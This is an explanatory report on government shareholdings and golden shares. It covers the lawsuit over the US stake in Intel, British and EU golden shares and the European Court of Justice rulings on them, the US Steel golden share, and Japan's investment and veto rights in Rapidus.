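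Paisner calls Commerce's duty to vote with the board a private benefit to the directors, because it makes them harder to remove and no other stockholder benefits. He says the board could have issued non-voting stock instead. Lutnick's public remarks that week suggest that the administration might have accepted that.

The directors could argue that the voting duty protects all stockholders from a government that might otherwise vote nearly a tenth of Intel's shares for political ends. Non-voting stock would have given the same protection without giving the board extra votes. Those votes made no difference at the 2026 annual meeting, though they could matter in a closer contest.

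Paisner raises two other conflicts. He says Trump's attack on Tan showed the other directors what might happen to them if they refused. He also objects to Intel's choice of Skadden as its law firm, alleging that Skadden's advice was compromised because it had agreed in March 2025 to provide $100 million of free legal work for causes the president supported. Skadden was one of several firms that made such deals after Trump issued punitive orders against their competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*. No court has found that the deal compromised Skadden's advice.

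The alleged conflicts also affect whether the derivative claims can proceed. Normally the board decides whether a company should sue, so a stockholder who brings a derivative suit must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Paisner did not ask. Eleven of the twelve directors he is suing were on the board when it approved the deal, and he argues that most of them can't judge it impartially. Intel had told him in December 2025 that the agreement was in the company's best interests. If the judge thinks the directors were independent enough to decide whether Intel should sue, he could dismiss the derivative claims without ruling on whether Commerce had the power to take the shares.

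Paisner says the deal was effectively complete when Tan left the White House on 11 August, and that the board's later approval was "mere window dressing". This is in some tension with his claim of coercion. The minutes of 20 August show that directors still found the terms unattractive, which fits poorly with a completed deal and better with coercion.

### From Delaware to federal court

Paisner began by asking Intel for its records in November 2025, under the Delaware law that gives stockholders a limited right to inspect them. Intel refused at first, then gave him some board minutes and directors' questionnaires under a confidentiality agreement. It withheld the Secure Enclave contract, citing confidentiality. Without the minutes, Paisner would have had little beyond press reports and the president's posts.

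He sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April. The department used a law that lets federal agencies and officers move cases against them out of state courts. Federal judge Richard G. Andrews will therefore have to consider both the question of federal power and questions about directors' duties that usually go to Chancery.

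On 21 May, Intel and its directors filed a motion to dismiss the case, and Lutnick and Commerce filed another, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The judge will presumably consider both motions at the hearing on 10 December 2026.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. Letting the case continue would therefore not mean that Andrews had found extortion by the government, but Paisner would probably be able to demand more documents and question witnesses, perhaps including Shapiro. If Andrews dismisses the case because the CHIPS Act permits the stake, other federal shareholdings under the Act would have a firmer basis. If he dismisses it because Paisner should have asked the board first, the question of authority would remain open.

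### What cancelling the shares would change

Paisner wants the court to declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, return the escrowed stock to Intel and order damages. He does not ask the court to make Intel repay the grant money.

Based on the latest share counts, cancelling the roughly 284 million shares that Commerce held outright in March would leave Intel with about 4.76 billion outstanding. Every other stockholder's stake would grow by about 6%, and the escrowed shares could no longer dilute those stakes further. Intel's board would lose its reliable block of votes, and Intel could sell control of its foundry business without a penalty under the warrant.

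The money would be harder to sort out. Commerce would surely argue that Intel cannot keep $5.7 billion and also take back the stock it gave in exchange. Paisner answers that the money was Intel's under the grant contract. But that contract also imposed milestones and reporting duties, which might return if the court undid their removal too. The government could then lose its shares but have more say than it does now over when and where Intel builds.

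A narrower ruling could also increase the government's influence. Paisner separately claims that the voting duty diluted his own votes. If a court struck down only that duty and left the shares in place, Commerce could vote them as it chose. Paisner doesn't ask for that outcome, which would do little to address objections to government power over Intel.

### Congress and federal shareholding

Congress could settle the question of authority for future deals by passing a law. According to Taylor-Kale, in July 2026 it was considering a change to the Defense Production Act that would formally let the president take equity stakes in companies. The Act lets the president direct and support industry for national defence. It was due for renewal by 30 September, which gave Congress a chance to set terms.

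Such a law would not necessarily make the Intel agreement lawful. Unless it covered deals already made, the court could still decide the case under the law as it stood in August 2025. Paisner might cite the proposal as evidence that the president lacked the power before. That evidence would be weak, because legislatures often settle disputes about a power the government already claims by writing it into law.

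Support for federal stakes has crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, backed the Intel plan before the deal closed, according to Slashdot. Taylor-Kale criticises the administration's methods and welcomes the lawsuit, but thinks public shareholding can be useful where private investors neglect industries that defence depends on. She wants Congress to define when an agency may take a stake, and to guard against conflicts of interest and political favouritism. She counts about 30 deals by July 2026, with few details available on how the administration structured them.

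Rules of this kind would address questions that the lawsuit can't. Even if Paisner wins, a court would decide only whether this agreement was lawful, not how an agency should choose companies, what price it should pay or whether it may use a grant it has already awarded as a bargaining tool.

### Pressure before ownership

The government got Intel's board to accept a version of the terms that directors had found unattractive two days earlier. It owned no Intel shares at the time, but it had leverage from the unpaid grants, the president's public attack on Tan, a deadline and the prospect of help with customers. The court papers don't show how much each of these influenced the board, or how much the improved terms did. Intel's need for cash probably made all of them more effective.

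Under company law, only Intel's board could approve the issue of new shares, so the administration put pressure on the board. Trump dropped his demand that Tan resign, although nothing in the agreement protected Tan's job.

The deal reduced this leverage because Commerce could no longer withhold the grant. The government still had the unpaid Secure Enclave money, its regulatory powers and the president's ability to criticise Intel in public, none of which depends on the shares.

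That same month, the administration also required Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in exchange for export licences (Fortune, 2025). That demand relied on the government's control of exports. According to Rosciglione, Trump publicly posted in November 2026 urging Nvidia's board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board soon did. The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that Trump's post changed their decision.

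## Golden shares in privatised European companies and in US Steel

In June 2025, two months before the Intel deal, the Trump administration gained a golden share in US Steel that lets it stop the company from closing its mills. It paid nothing for this power and has no claim on the company's profits. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) describes the share as the US government's first golden share. European governments had used golden shares since the 1980s, and the European Court of Justice had established when a state may keep one.

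### British privatisations

The British government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s and early 1990s. In some of them it kept a single golden share, and the company's articles gave that share rights that no ordinary share had. The main aim was to keep out foreign buyers, according to The Independent, which counted fourteen golden shares in the late 1990s, in companies such as Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and the National Grid.

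In electricity and water companies, the golden share typically barred any shareholder from controlling more than 15% of the votes. A bidder needs more than half the votes to take over a company, so nobody could take over one of these companies unless the government lifted the limit.

In 1996 the cap stopped America's Southern Company from taking over National Power, one of Britain's large electricity generators. Southern was considering a bid of more than £8 billion when Ian Lang, the trade and industry secretary, announced that he would keep the golden shares in National Power and its competitor PowerGen. He wanted both companies to stay independent while the market was not yet fully competitive, and said he might give up the shares once there was "adequate competition". According to The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators*, the decision puzzled analysts because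 it seemed to rule out every bidder, including those with no other interests in British electricity. National Power's shares fell by 32p to 527p, or about 6%, and PowerGen's by 12p to 536p, or about 2%.

The government had already given up its golden shares in the 12 regional electricity companies in March 1995. Within two years, other companies had bought or merged with all but one of them, and most of the buyers were foreign, according to *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera for the European Commission. The first bid for a water company came two months after its golden share ended. The speed of these bids suggests that the cap had held buyers back.

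### The European Court of Justice's test

The EU treaty bans restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and other countries. The European Commission argued that many golden shares broke this rule, and from 1999 it took several governments to the European Court of Justice. The court held that a golden share restricts the movement of capital even if it treats domestic and foreign investors alike, because it can discourage people from buying the company's shares.

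A government can still keep a golden share if it protects an important public interest, such as energy supplies in a crisis. The share must suit that purpose and go no further than necessary. A government that relies on public security has to point to a genuine and serious threat. Saving or earning money for the state is never a sufficient reason, and the court rejected Portugal's attempt to rely on it, according to the court's summary of the 2002 rulings.

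Britain lost its case over its golden share in BAA, which owned several British airports. BAA's articles required the government's consent before the company could sell an airport or wind itself up, and they capped any shareholder at 15% of the votes. The British government argued that these were ordinary provisions of private company law and did not affect access to the market. The court disagreed in *Commission v Spain and Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), so a state cannot avoid the treaty by writing its powers into a company's articles. Britain had chosen not to argue that the public interest justified the share, so the court never decided whether protecting airports could have justified it. Britain changed the rules in July 2004, according to European Sources Online.

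Two rulings from June 2002 better show what conditions a golden share must meet to be upheld, because both governments defended theirs on public-interest grounds.

France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Anyone who wanted to own more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf needed a minister's approval first. The minister could also oppose the sale of Elf's majority stakes in four subsidiaries, or their use as security for a loan. France argued that in an oil crisis it would have to requisition Elf's reserves abroad, and that it could do so only if the company's top decision-makers stayed in France.

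In *Commission v France* (2002), the court accepted the aim of the golden share but struck it down because the French decree referred only to the "national interest", so investors could not know in advance when the minister would refuse approval. The court rejected the veto over the four subsidiaries for the same reason, even though the veto covered a short list of assets and did not require anyone to seek approval in advance.

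Belgium had golden shares in SNTC, a pipeline company, and Distrigaz, a gas company. If either company planned to sell its pipelines or other strategic assets, use them as security or change their purpose, the energy minister had 21 days after being notified to object. Two government representatives also sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The decision became final if the minister did not annul it within another eight working days. If the representatives had been invited to the board meeting, the company would know within 12 working days whether its decision stood.

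Belgium told the European Court of Justice that the minister had to give formal reasons for any objection and that the companies could challenge it before the country's highest administrative court. The Commission did not contradict this, and the Court of Justice upheld both golden shares in *Commission v Belgium* (2002).

The French and Belgian decrees were more alike in wording than the results suggest. The Belgian minister could object to a sale that harmed the "national interest in the energy sector", which is an imprecise standard. But Belgium tied the power to energy supply and to particular assets, set deadlines for using it, required reasons and allowed appeals. These limits probably did as much to save the Belgian shares as the criterion did.

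Each limit also depends on the others. With criteria, a buyer knows what to expect and a judge has something to check a decision against. Spain's rules for approving major decisions at the oil company Repsol, the electricity company Endesa and the telecoms company Telefónica failed partly because Spanish judges could hear appeals but had no precise criteria for deciding them. A deadline stops a government from blocking a deal by not answering, since a buyer's financing may not last through months of waiting. A minister who has to defend a refusal in court will find it harder to use the veto to reward a political ally or punish a critic.

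The Commission also objected that the Belgian shares could not guarantee a supply of gas, because a veto can only block actions. It suggested long-term supply contracts or licences instead. The court answered that these might not allow a fast enough reaction in a crisis. The court was probably right about speed, but Belgium's minister still could not make SNTC build a pipeline.

### The terms of the US Steel share

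The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $55 a share, or nearly $15 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump had also opposed it as a candidate, but in office he ordered a new review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses. He approved the sale in June on condition that the two companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement committed Nippon Steel to invest $11 billion in US Steel by 2028 and gave the US government the golden share. The purchase closed on 18 June.

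US Steel's charter calls the golden share Class G Preferred Stock. Levy, a reporter for the Associated Press, and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* list the decisions for which the company needs the holder's consent:

- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised;
- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home out of the United States;
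- closing or idling plants before dates set in the charter;
- moving production or jobs abroad;
- buying competing businesses in the United States;
- merging with another company;
- certain decisions on trade, labour and buying materials abroad.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* adds pricing strategies and executive pay to the decisions the golden share covers, though neither Levy nor The Deep Dive mentions them. If this broader reading is right, the president has a say in routine company decisions.

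US Steel's charter names Donald Trump as the person whose written consent the company needs while he is president. After he leaves office, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). A White House official said instead that future presidents could use the veto themselves or choose someone else to hold it. The charter would presumably prevail if the two conflicted, but a president can also tell both departments what to do.

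In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, Trump delegated the golden share's powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. He also used the share's right to appoint a director, choosing David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who had presented the government's offer to Intel. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

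The president chooses one of the board's three independent directors and, according to an unnamed source in Spotlight PA (2025), can reject candidates for the other two places. Shapiro cannot outvote the board alone, but he would normally see its papers and so could learn about a plan to close a mill before the company announced it. His two roles might also conflict, because he owes loyalty to the company as a director but works for the department that decides whether to veto its plans.

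The share has no end date, but some of the protection for plants expires on dates set in the charter. The share may therefore become weaker over time, even if nobody changes its terms.

Any action that US Steel takes without a required consent is void under its charter. This is a powerful remedy against a merger or a change of name, which would have no legal effect. It is less useful if the company lets a furnace go cold, because voiding the decision would not restart the furnace. The government would need a court order or some other way to make the company act. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*, judged the government's enforcement options "relatively weak", as the Harvard Law Review notes.

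US Steel would also find it hard to challenge the share itself. The law behind CFIUS lets the government "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions on a foreign purchase, and bars courts from reviewing a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a company must see the unclassified evidence against it and have a chance to answer, but the government can hold a new hearing and reach the same decision.

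European judges would probably have struck down a golden share like US Steel's. The company needs presidential consent before taking certain decisions, and its charter, as Levy and The Deep Dive describe it, lists those decisions but not the grounds on which the president may refuse. The rest of the national security agreement is confidential and could contain deadlines or criteria, but a buyer of one of US Steel's mills could not use unpublished criteria to predict the president's answer.

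### Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the purchase closed, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works in southern Illinois, where about 800 people worked. It planned to concentrate on two other sites, according to The Japan Times (2025). The Harvard Law Review wrote that the employees would soon have been out of work, but *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), from the steel industry association AIST, reported that the company had told them it would end operations in November and keep paying them.

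Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told David Burritt, US Steel's chief executive, that the administration would not allow it. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply Granite City with slabs "indefinitely". It said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility".

Accounts differ on whether the government formally used its veto. The Wall Street Journal's source said Lutnick had told Burritt that Trump was invoking the golden share, and the Harvard Law Review later said the government had exercised its right. But the White House said in a statement quoted by Transport Topics that it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The Associated Press likewise reported that Lutnick had passed on a message that Trump would exercise the power. The White House had little reason to play down its success, so its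 wording is the best evidence, and it suggests that US Steel gave way before the government formally refused.

A formal refusal matters less at US Steel than it would under a European veto. A Belgian minister had to object within 21 days, but US Steel needs written consent before it closes or idles a protected plant, so the president can stop a closure by doing nothing. Once Lutnick had said that consent would not come, formally refusing it would have added little.

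The plan may not have needed consent. US Steel apparently announced it without asking, perhaps because it believed that a plant with workers on its payroll and working machines was neither closed nor idle. The threat settled the matter before anybody had to interpret the charter, so it remains unclear how far a company can shrink a plant before the veto applies.

Politicians had also put pressure on US Steel. Nikki Budzinski, who represents Granite City in Congress, said the company had reversed its decision "after we put the pressure on". Nippon Steel also had good reason to stay on friendly terms with a president who had just approved its purchase of US Steel. The golden share probably made a difference even so, because it gave the threat behind a political complaint a legal basis. In April 2026 the Harvard Law Review wrote that US Steel was still complying, but its evidence was a newspaper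 report from the previous September.

A veto normally preserves whatever a company is already doing. Granite City was making steel, so the veto there had much the same effect as an order to keep producing. The veto over cuts to the $11 billion investment works similarly, because once Nippon Steel had promised the money, it needed consent to withdraw it. A government that wants a chipmaker to build something new could therefore get a promise to build it first, and then a veto over any decision to scale back or abandon the project. But a veto does not make a plant profitable, and a company that has to keep an unwanted plant open can still decline to buy new equipment for it unless another promise covers that spending.

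### Comparison with the Intel stake

The US government owns almost none of US Steel, but a mill with a protected date cannot close without the government's consent. At Intel, the government has a large shareholding but no veto, so it would have no say as a shareholder if the company decided to close a factory.

The warrant makes it expensive for Intel to sell control of its foundry business but does not forbid the sale, whereas US Steel cannot complete a merger covered by its charter without government consent.

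The US Steel share has a firmer legal basis than the Intel stake, because Congress expressly lets CFIUS impose conditions on foreign purchases, while the authority for the Intel stake is still in dispute. But the government can use the CFIUS power only when there is a foreign buyer, so it could not have used it to demand a golden share in Intel in August 2025. It might be able to if a foreign company later tried to buy Intel's factories.

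### Arguments for golden shares

A golden share costs the state very little. The US Steel share cost nothing, while Commerce released billions of dollars for Intel shares that gave it no power over factories. A golden share may still cost investors money. National Power's shares fell about 6% when Lang kept the state's golden share in the company.

A golden share can also be narrow. Belgium's let the government protect pipelines without deciding what the companies charged or whom they hired, and the government did not use its powers for at least the first four years. The US Steel golden share covers a much longer list of decisions. Each has a plausible link to keeping steel production in the United States, but together they include many of the largest decisions an owner might want to make.

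The government's powers over US Steel are only partly visible to the public, which weakens the argument supporters can make that a veto written into a charter is easier to see than a minister's telephone call. The security agreement is not public, although the charter is. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025) reports that the steelworkers' union said after the deal that it still did not know key parts of it. At Granite City, the government used its power through a private conversation, which became public because somebody told a newspaper.

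The Harvard Law Review defends the US Steel share on different grounds, arguing that it allows flexibility. Ordinary CFIUS agreements usually set fixed rules. With a golden share, a company can explain why it needs to close a plant, and the government can agree if circumstances have changed. This is an advantage when nobody can predict what a steel or chip company will need in twenty years. But it also leaves investors unsure what the government will allow, and the European court struck down the French and Spanish rules for leaving officials that much discretion.

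A golden share may also make a sale possible. Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, and Trump allowed it after the companies accepted a golden share and promised more investment. US Steel's stockholders received $55 a share, when an American competitor had offered $35. Oxera similarly suggests that some European governments might have kept whole companies in state ownership if they could not have kept special rights.

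### Arguments against golden shares

Critics of the US Steel share worry most that it will be used politically, and its terms give them reason to. Trump has said, "We have a golden share, which I control." A president could protect a mill in a state that matters in the next election and let another close, without having to explain the difference to a court. The workers' union may also find it more useful to lobby the White House than to bargain with the company. Keeping plants open was one of the share's stated purposes from the start, so the Granite City case does not prove such favouritism. A pattern of decisions that followed politics more closely than steel production would be clearer evidence.

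The evidence that golden shares lower a company's value is mixed. Oxera cites one study of a large international sample that found a significant negative effect on share prices over the long term. Its own comparison of six European companies with similar firms was inconclusive, as some did worse and others did better on at least some financial measures. Oxera said this was partly because good comparisons were hard to find, since the other firms were often in different countries or still partly state-owned. Share prices mostly did not jump when governments or courts announced the end of golden shares, perhaps because investors had expected it. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that BAA's shares rose by less than 2% after the 2003 ruling.

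The evidence on takeovers is stronger. Soon after the golden shares in Britain's electricity and water companies ended, bidders paid well above the market price for the companies, a premium stockholders had been missing out on while the golden shares were in force. Share prices also rose at companies that had not received bids, seemingly because investors expected them to become targets too or to gain in some other way from mergers in the sector.

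These findings apply best to golden shares that restrict who can own a company. Oxera treats vetoes over management decisions separately, because their effect depends on how well the government uses them. A veto that keeps a mill open, for example, could protect a useful supply of steel or waste money that the company needed for a better mill. Researchers can no longer use US Steel's share price to judge the effect, because Nippon Steel now owns the whole company.

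Nippon Steel accepted the terms of the golden share and raised its promised spending, but by then it had spent 18 months pursuing US Steel and could not easily walk away. Its purchase therefore doesn't settle whether golden shares deter investors. The next foreign buyer's offer for an American manufacturer will be a better test, because that buyer will know from the start that the government may ask for a similar share.

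## Japan's shares and veto rights in Rapidus

Japan has both a large shareholding in Rapidus, as the US government has in Intel, and a golden share, as the US has in US Steel. By June 2026 the state had supplied more than half of the company's capital, but it had accepted a tight limit on its votes, which came to 11.5% in February. It can claim many more votes if Rapidus gets into serious trouble. Its golden share lets it veto 13 kinds of decision, including mergers, share transfers and contracts about important technology, but not ordinary sales to customers or the closure of a factory.

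### Rapidus and the law behind the investment

Rapidus has never sold a chip, and it wants to start with some of the most advanced. It has been developing its 2-nanometre process with IBM since 2022 and is equipping a factory at Chitose in Hokkaido. Nohara, the METI director-general in charge of the project, told the ministry's panel of outside experts in June 2025 that almost the whole world depended on TSMC's factories in Taiwan for such chips. Japan wanted its own source, which could also serve as an alternative for other countries.

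At first the state funded Rapidus through research contracts, which gave it no shares. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) caps the contracts at 1.72 trillion yen for fiscal 2022 to 2025 and adds 631.5 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which began in April 2026.

In spring 2025 the Japanese parliament amended the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing so that the state could also own shares in a chipmaker. The minister now names a type of chip that Japan needs, invites companies to apply and selects the one best able to make it. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which had mostly worked on software, cybersecurity and digital skills, can then buy shares in that company. It can also provide buildings and machines in exchange for shares, guarantee the company's debts and make loans that rank behind other creditors' claims.

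METI limited the first competition to logic chips of 2 nanometres or less. Mori, a panel member from the investment firm Japan Industrial Partners, objected that this looked like a law for Rapidus alone. An official replied that TSMC could also apply, though he doubted it wanted to build such a factory in Japan, according to the minutes in METI's *第３回 産業構造審議会 商務流通情報分科会 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2025). METI selected Rapidus on 21 November 2025.

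IPA invested 100 billion yen in February 2026, alongside 167.6 billion from 32 companies, including Sony, SoftBank and Fujitsu. It added 150 billion yen (about $943 million) in June. In October the press reported that the government planned to invest another 400 billion through fiscal 2029.

### Votes in normal times

METI wanted the state to be the largest shareholder, but with no more votes than that required. METI's *指摘事項等*, which sets the terms for IPA's shares, therefore limits IPA's share of the votes in normal times to one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder's, however much IPA has invested. After the February round IPA had 11.5% of the votes, so the largest private shareholder presumably had 10.5%.

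IPA holds the rest of its investment in non-voting class shares. If every private share cost the same and carries a vote, only about 23 billion of IPA's first 100 billion yen went into voting shares. The June payment should have added almost no voting shares.

IPA's limit rises and falls with the largest private shareholder's stake. IPA could hold 21% if a private shareholder built up a stake of 20%, but it would have to reduce its holding to 7% if the largest private shareholder sold down to 6%.

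With 11.5%, IPA can decide little alone. Two private shareholders with 6% each could outvote it, and it has far less than the third of the votes needed to block a special resolution. IPA also needs the minister's consent before it votes. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) explains that, under a notice in force since 17 February 2026, the minister consents if the vote would help achieve the government's aims for semiconductors.

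IPA has one stronger power in normal times. If the shareholders are deadlocked over electing directors, issuing shares or changing the articles for a stock market listing, IPA may settle the matter after consulting Rapidus and the private shareholders. The panel recommended this in its opinion on the selection, METI's *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025), because it worried that shareholders might vote down such proposals for so long that the company could not function.

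If the private shareholders split between two candidates for the board and neither gets a majority for months, IPA could choose between them with only about a ninth of the votes. METI did not specify in its terms how long a deadlock must last or how IPA's choice would bind the private shareholders, who have probably agreed by contract to vote for it.

### Emergencies

METI's terms let IPA claim more votes in three situations:

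- Rapidus has tried to improve its business but is still likely to become unable to pay its debts, or to owe more than it owns, in the short to medium term.
- Its main managers cannot work for a long period, for instance because of illness or an accident.
- Someone discovers false accounts, a breach of the law, a serious breach of contract or false reports to the government.

Talks with the company must also have produced no concrete prospect of improvement. If the minister agrees that these tests are met, IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones until its percentage of the votes equals its percentage of all the shares. The terms don't specify when, if ever, IPA would have to give the extra votes back.

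The state could help create the emergency that gives it control, because Rapidus depends heavily on public money and does not expect positive operating cash flow until about fiscal 2029. A late factory, a high rate of faulty chips or a refusal to follow METI's advice is not an emergency by itself. But if METI withheld a payment because too many chips were faulty, Rapidus might soon be unable to pay its bills, which would be an emergency. Nothing suggests that METI plans to do this, and private shareholders who had just invested 167.6 billion yen would fight it.

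### The reported ceilings of 40% and 60%

Press reports differ on the maximum share of votes IPA could have in an emergency. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) put it at 40%, and the Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*, citing the Nikkei newspaper, at 60%.

The two figures roughly match different stages of the investment. Rapidus (2026) gave its paid-in capital after the February round as 274.95 billion yen. IPA had supplied 100 billion yen of that and private investors had supplied the other 175 billion, including about 7 billion invested before the round.

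| Stage | State money (billion yen) | Private money (billion yen) | State's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After February 2026 | 100 | 175 | 36% |
| After June 2026 | 250 | 175 | 59% |
| State adds 400, private investors add nothing | 650 | 175 | 79% |
| State adds 400, private money reaches 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 | 39% |

These calculations assume that every yen bought the same number of shares. METI required IPA and the other investors to pay the same price, but the founders may have paid less, which would make the state's percentages a little lower. Jiji's figure of 40% is higher than the calculated share. It may be rounded, or some private shares may carry no votes.

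The panel wanted IPA to reach two-thirds of the votes in an emergency, the threshold for a special resolution, or as close to that as its shares allowed. Murakami, Rapidus's finance chief, told reporters that the state's votes would rise to two-thirds or more if the company had serious problems. On the June figures, they would rise only to 59%. IPA could then elect every director, but could not be sure of passing the special resolution needed to change the articles or approve a merger. It could do so alone only if the owners of at least about 29% of the private shares stayed away from the meeting, which is unlikely because a few dozen companies own most of those shares.

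Another 100 billion yen from the state, with no new private money, would bring IPA to two-thirds. But METI also wants private investors to put in about 1 trillion yen, which would lower the state's percentage. Even after the state invests the further 400 billion yen, about 150 billion yen of new private investment would keep IPA below two-thirds. If private investment reached 1 trillion yen, IPA would have 39% of the votes in an emergency. It could then block a special resolution but would need other shareholders' votes to elect a director.

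Research contracts paid for the Chitose factory and its machines, which the state plans to exchange for more shares in Rapidus. Nohara told the panel that this would take the state's investment far above the private total. The number of shares would depend on how the state and Rapidus value the equipment, and Mori pointed out that the machines would have almost no book value left after about five years.

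### The 13 matters under the golden share

The golden share works in good times and bad, and does not depend on how many other shares IPA owns. METI's terms require IPA's consent for:

1. dissolving the company;
2. changing what the articles say about the company's purpose, its governing bodies, the number of shares it may issue, limits on share transfers or the rights of each class of share;
3. reducing its capital or capital reserve;
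4. electing or removing directors, if a private shareholder, alone or with joint holders, has at least 5% of the votes;
5. approving a transfer of its shares;
6. issuing shares or rights to acquire them, except for stock options that IPA has agreed to;
7. buying shares in another company;
8. setting up a company in which it would hold shares;
9. combining existing shares into a smaller number;
10. mergers, company splits, share exchanges and similar reorganisations, and the sale of all or an important part of the business;
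11. disposing of assets connected with core technology, if this could significantly affect the business;
12. signing, changing or transferring a contract about core technology, if this could significantly affect the business;
13. changing which of these matters the board must decide.

The veto applies to formal decisions by the company's governing bodies. Without the last item, the board could avoid the veto by letting a manager sign a technology contract without a board decision.

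IPA must consult the minister before it votes against a proposal, abstains or stays away from the vote. The minister agrees to this if passing the proposal would raise an economic security concern or make the government's semiconductor aims hard to achieve. Rapidus therefore needs IPA's approval, much as US Steel needs written consent, and IPA can block a decision by not taking part.

METI published these criteria because the panel wanted companies and investors to know what the veto was for, but the criteria are still broad. "Semiconductor aims" is not much more precise than the "national interest" in the French decree on Elf, and METI's summary of the notice, unlike the Belgian rules, gives no deadline for an answer. An investor in Rapidus therefore faces much the same uncertainty that the European Court of Justice objected to.

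Rapidus is not listed, and its shareholders need the company's approval to sell. Yamori, a panel member from Kobe University, had warned that an individual shareholder might sell to someone with very different ideas after the state had invested. The state can block such a sale with its veto over share transfers. The 32 companies that invested in February may therefore be unable to sell their shares before the listing unless the state accepts the buyer. The veto would probably not apply if a foreign company bought one of the 32, since that company would still own its Rapidus shares.

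The panel set the threshold for the veto over directors at 5% because investors commonly treat a stake of that size as large enough to influence a company's policy. It thought a dangerous change of directors was unlikely if no private shareholder held that much. The largest private shareholder held about 10.5% in February, so the veto applied then.

The veto lets IPA reject a director but not appoint one. But IPA can also settle deadlocks, and because it is a shareholder, on a literal reading it could reject every candidate and then settle the deadlock it had caused. The minister would first have to find that each candidate threatened economic security or the government's aims, and IPA would have to consult the other shareholders. Even so, the possibility gives private shareholders a reason to ask METI about candidates before proposing them.

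The selection rules define core technology as technology that is useful and central to making the selected chips and is not publicly known. Rapidus had to name its core technologies in the plan it submitted, but METI publishes only an outline, so a company negotiating with Rapidus may have to ask whether the veto covers its contract. The veto also applies only to deals that could significantly affect the business, which should exclude routine repairs and small purchases.

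### Four decisions

If an American AI company wanted to book a third of the Chitose factory's output for three years, Rapidus's managers could normally accept the order without IPA's consent, because no item on the veto list mentions supply contracts. The item on new shares would apply if the customer wanted shares in return for paying in advance, and the item on core technology contracts might apply if it wanted Rapidus to reveal how its process works.

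Every foundry customer needs a design kit, which contains some confidential information about the process. If the veto is read very broadly, it could therefore cover most large orders. METI is unlikely to want that, because it designed the state's rights to let management act quickly.

The veto applies much more clearly to technology licences to foreign companies. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, so that it can test and improve designs faster. If its plan listed this method as core technology, IPA could stop Rapidus from licensing it to a foreign chipmaker. Rapidus could license technology that was not on the list without IPA's consent. The same provision covers changes to existing contracts, so Rapidus may also need the state's consent to change its agreement with IBM.

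The golden share is most effective against a foreign takeover. It lets IPA block a buyer from acquiring existing shares, subscribing for new ones, merging with Rapidus or buying its business. If a buyer still gained a majority of the votes, IPA could reject its candidates for the board.

The golden share would probably not apply if Rapidus decided to make older, easier-to-make chips for cars instead of 2-nanometre processors, unless the change required a new purpose in the articles or the sale of an important part of the business. The 2025 law gives the state more direct power over such a change, because Rapidus needs the minister's approval to alter the plan for which METI selected it. According to METI's *変更後の選定実施計画の概要* (2025), Rapidus applied for a change on 12 December 2025 and received approval the same day, so the two sides had presumably agreed on it beforehand.

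The approved plan covers processors containing a six-transistor circuit no larger than 0.0187 square micrometres, built with gate-all-around transistors, a recent type. It would not cover older car chips. The state's power over the product plan comes from the law on aid, so the state would have it even if IPA owned no shares.

The golden share also does not cover some decisions that matter at US Steel. Rapidus can idle a production line, delay an investment or close a factory without IPA's consent as a shareholder, unless it is dissolving the company or selling the business. METI could object that Rapidus was departing from its plan, and could stop paying.

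### METI's reasons for restraint

The panel gave two main reasons for keeping the state's votes low. Managers have to decide quickly because technology and markets change fast in this industry. The panel also feared that if the state had many votes, politics, diplomacy and geopolitics would make it harder for Rapidus to find customers and funding. Shimizu, a METI official, had told the panel in June 2025 that being seen as under heavy state influence could damage Rapidus's reputation with customers and funders.

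The concern about customers is plausible. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said that most prospective customers were foreign, many of them in AI and high-performance computing. A chip designer that cannot easily switch foundries might worry that a government with many votes would favour Japanese buyers or use the designer's orders as leverage in a trade dispute. By April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had reached rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026).

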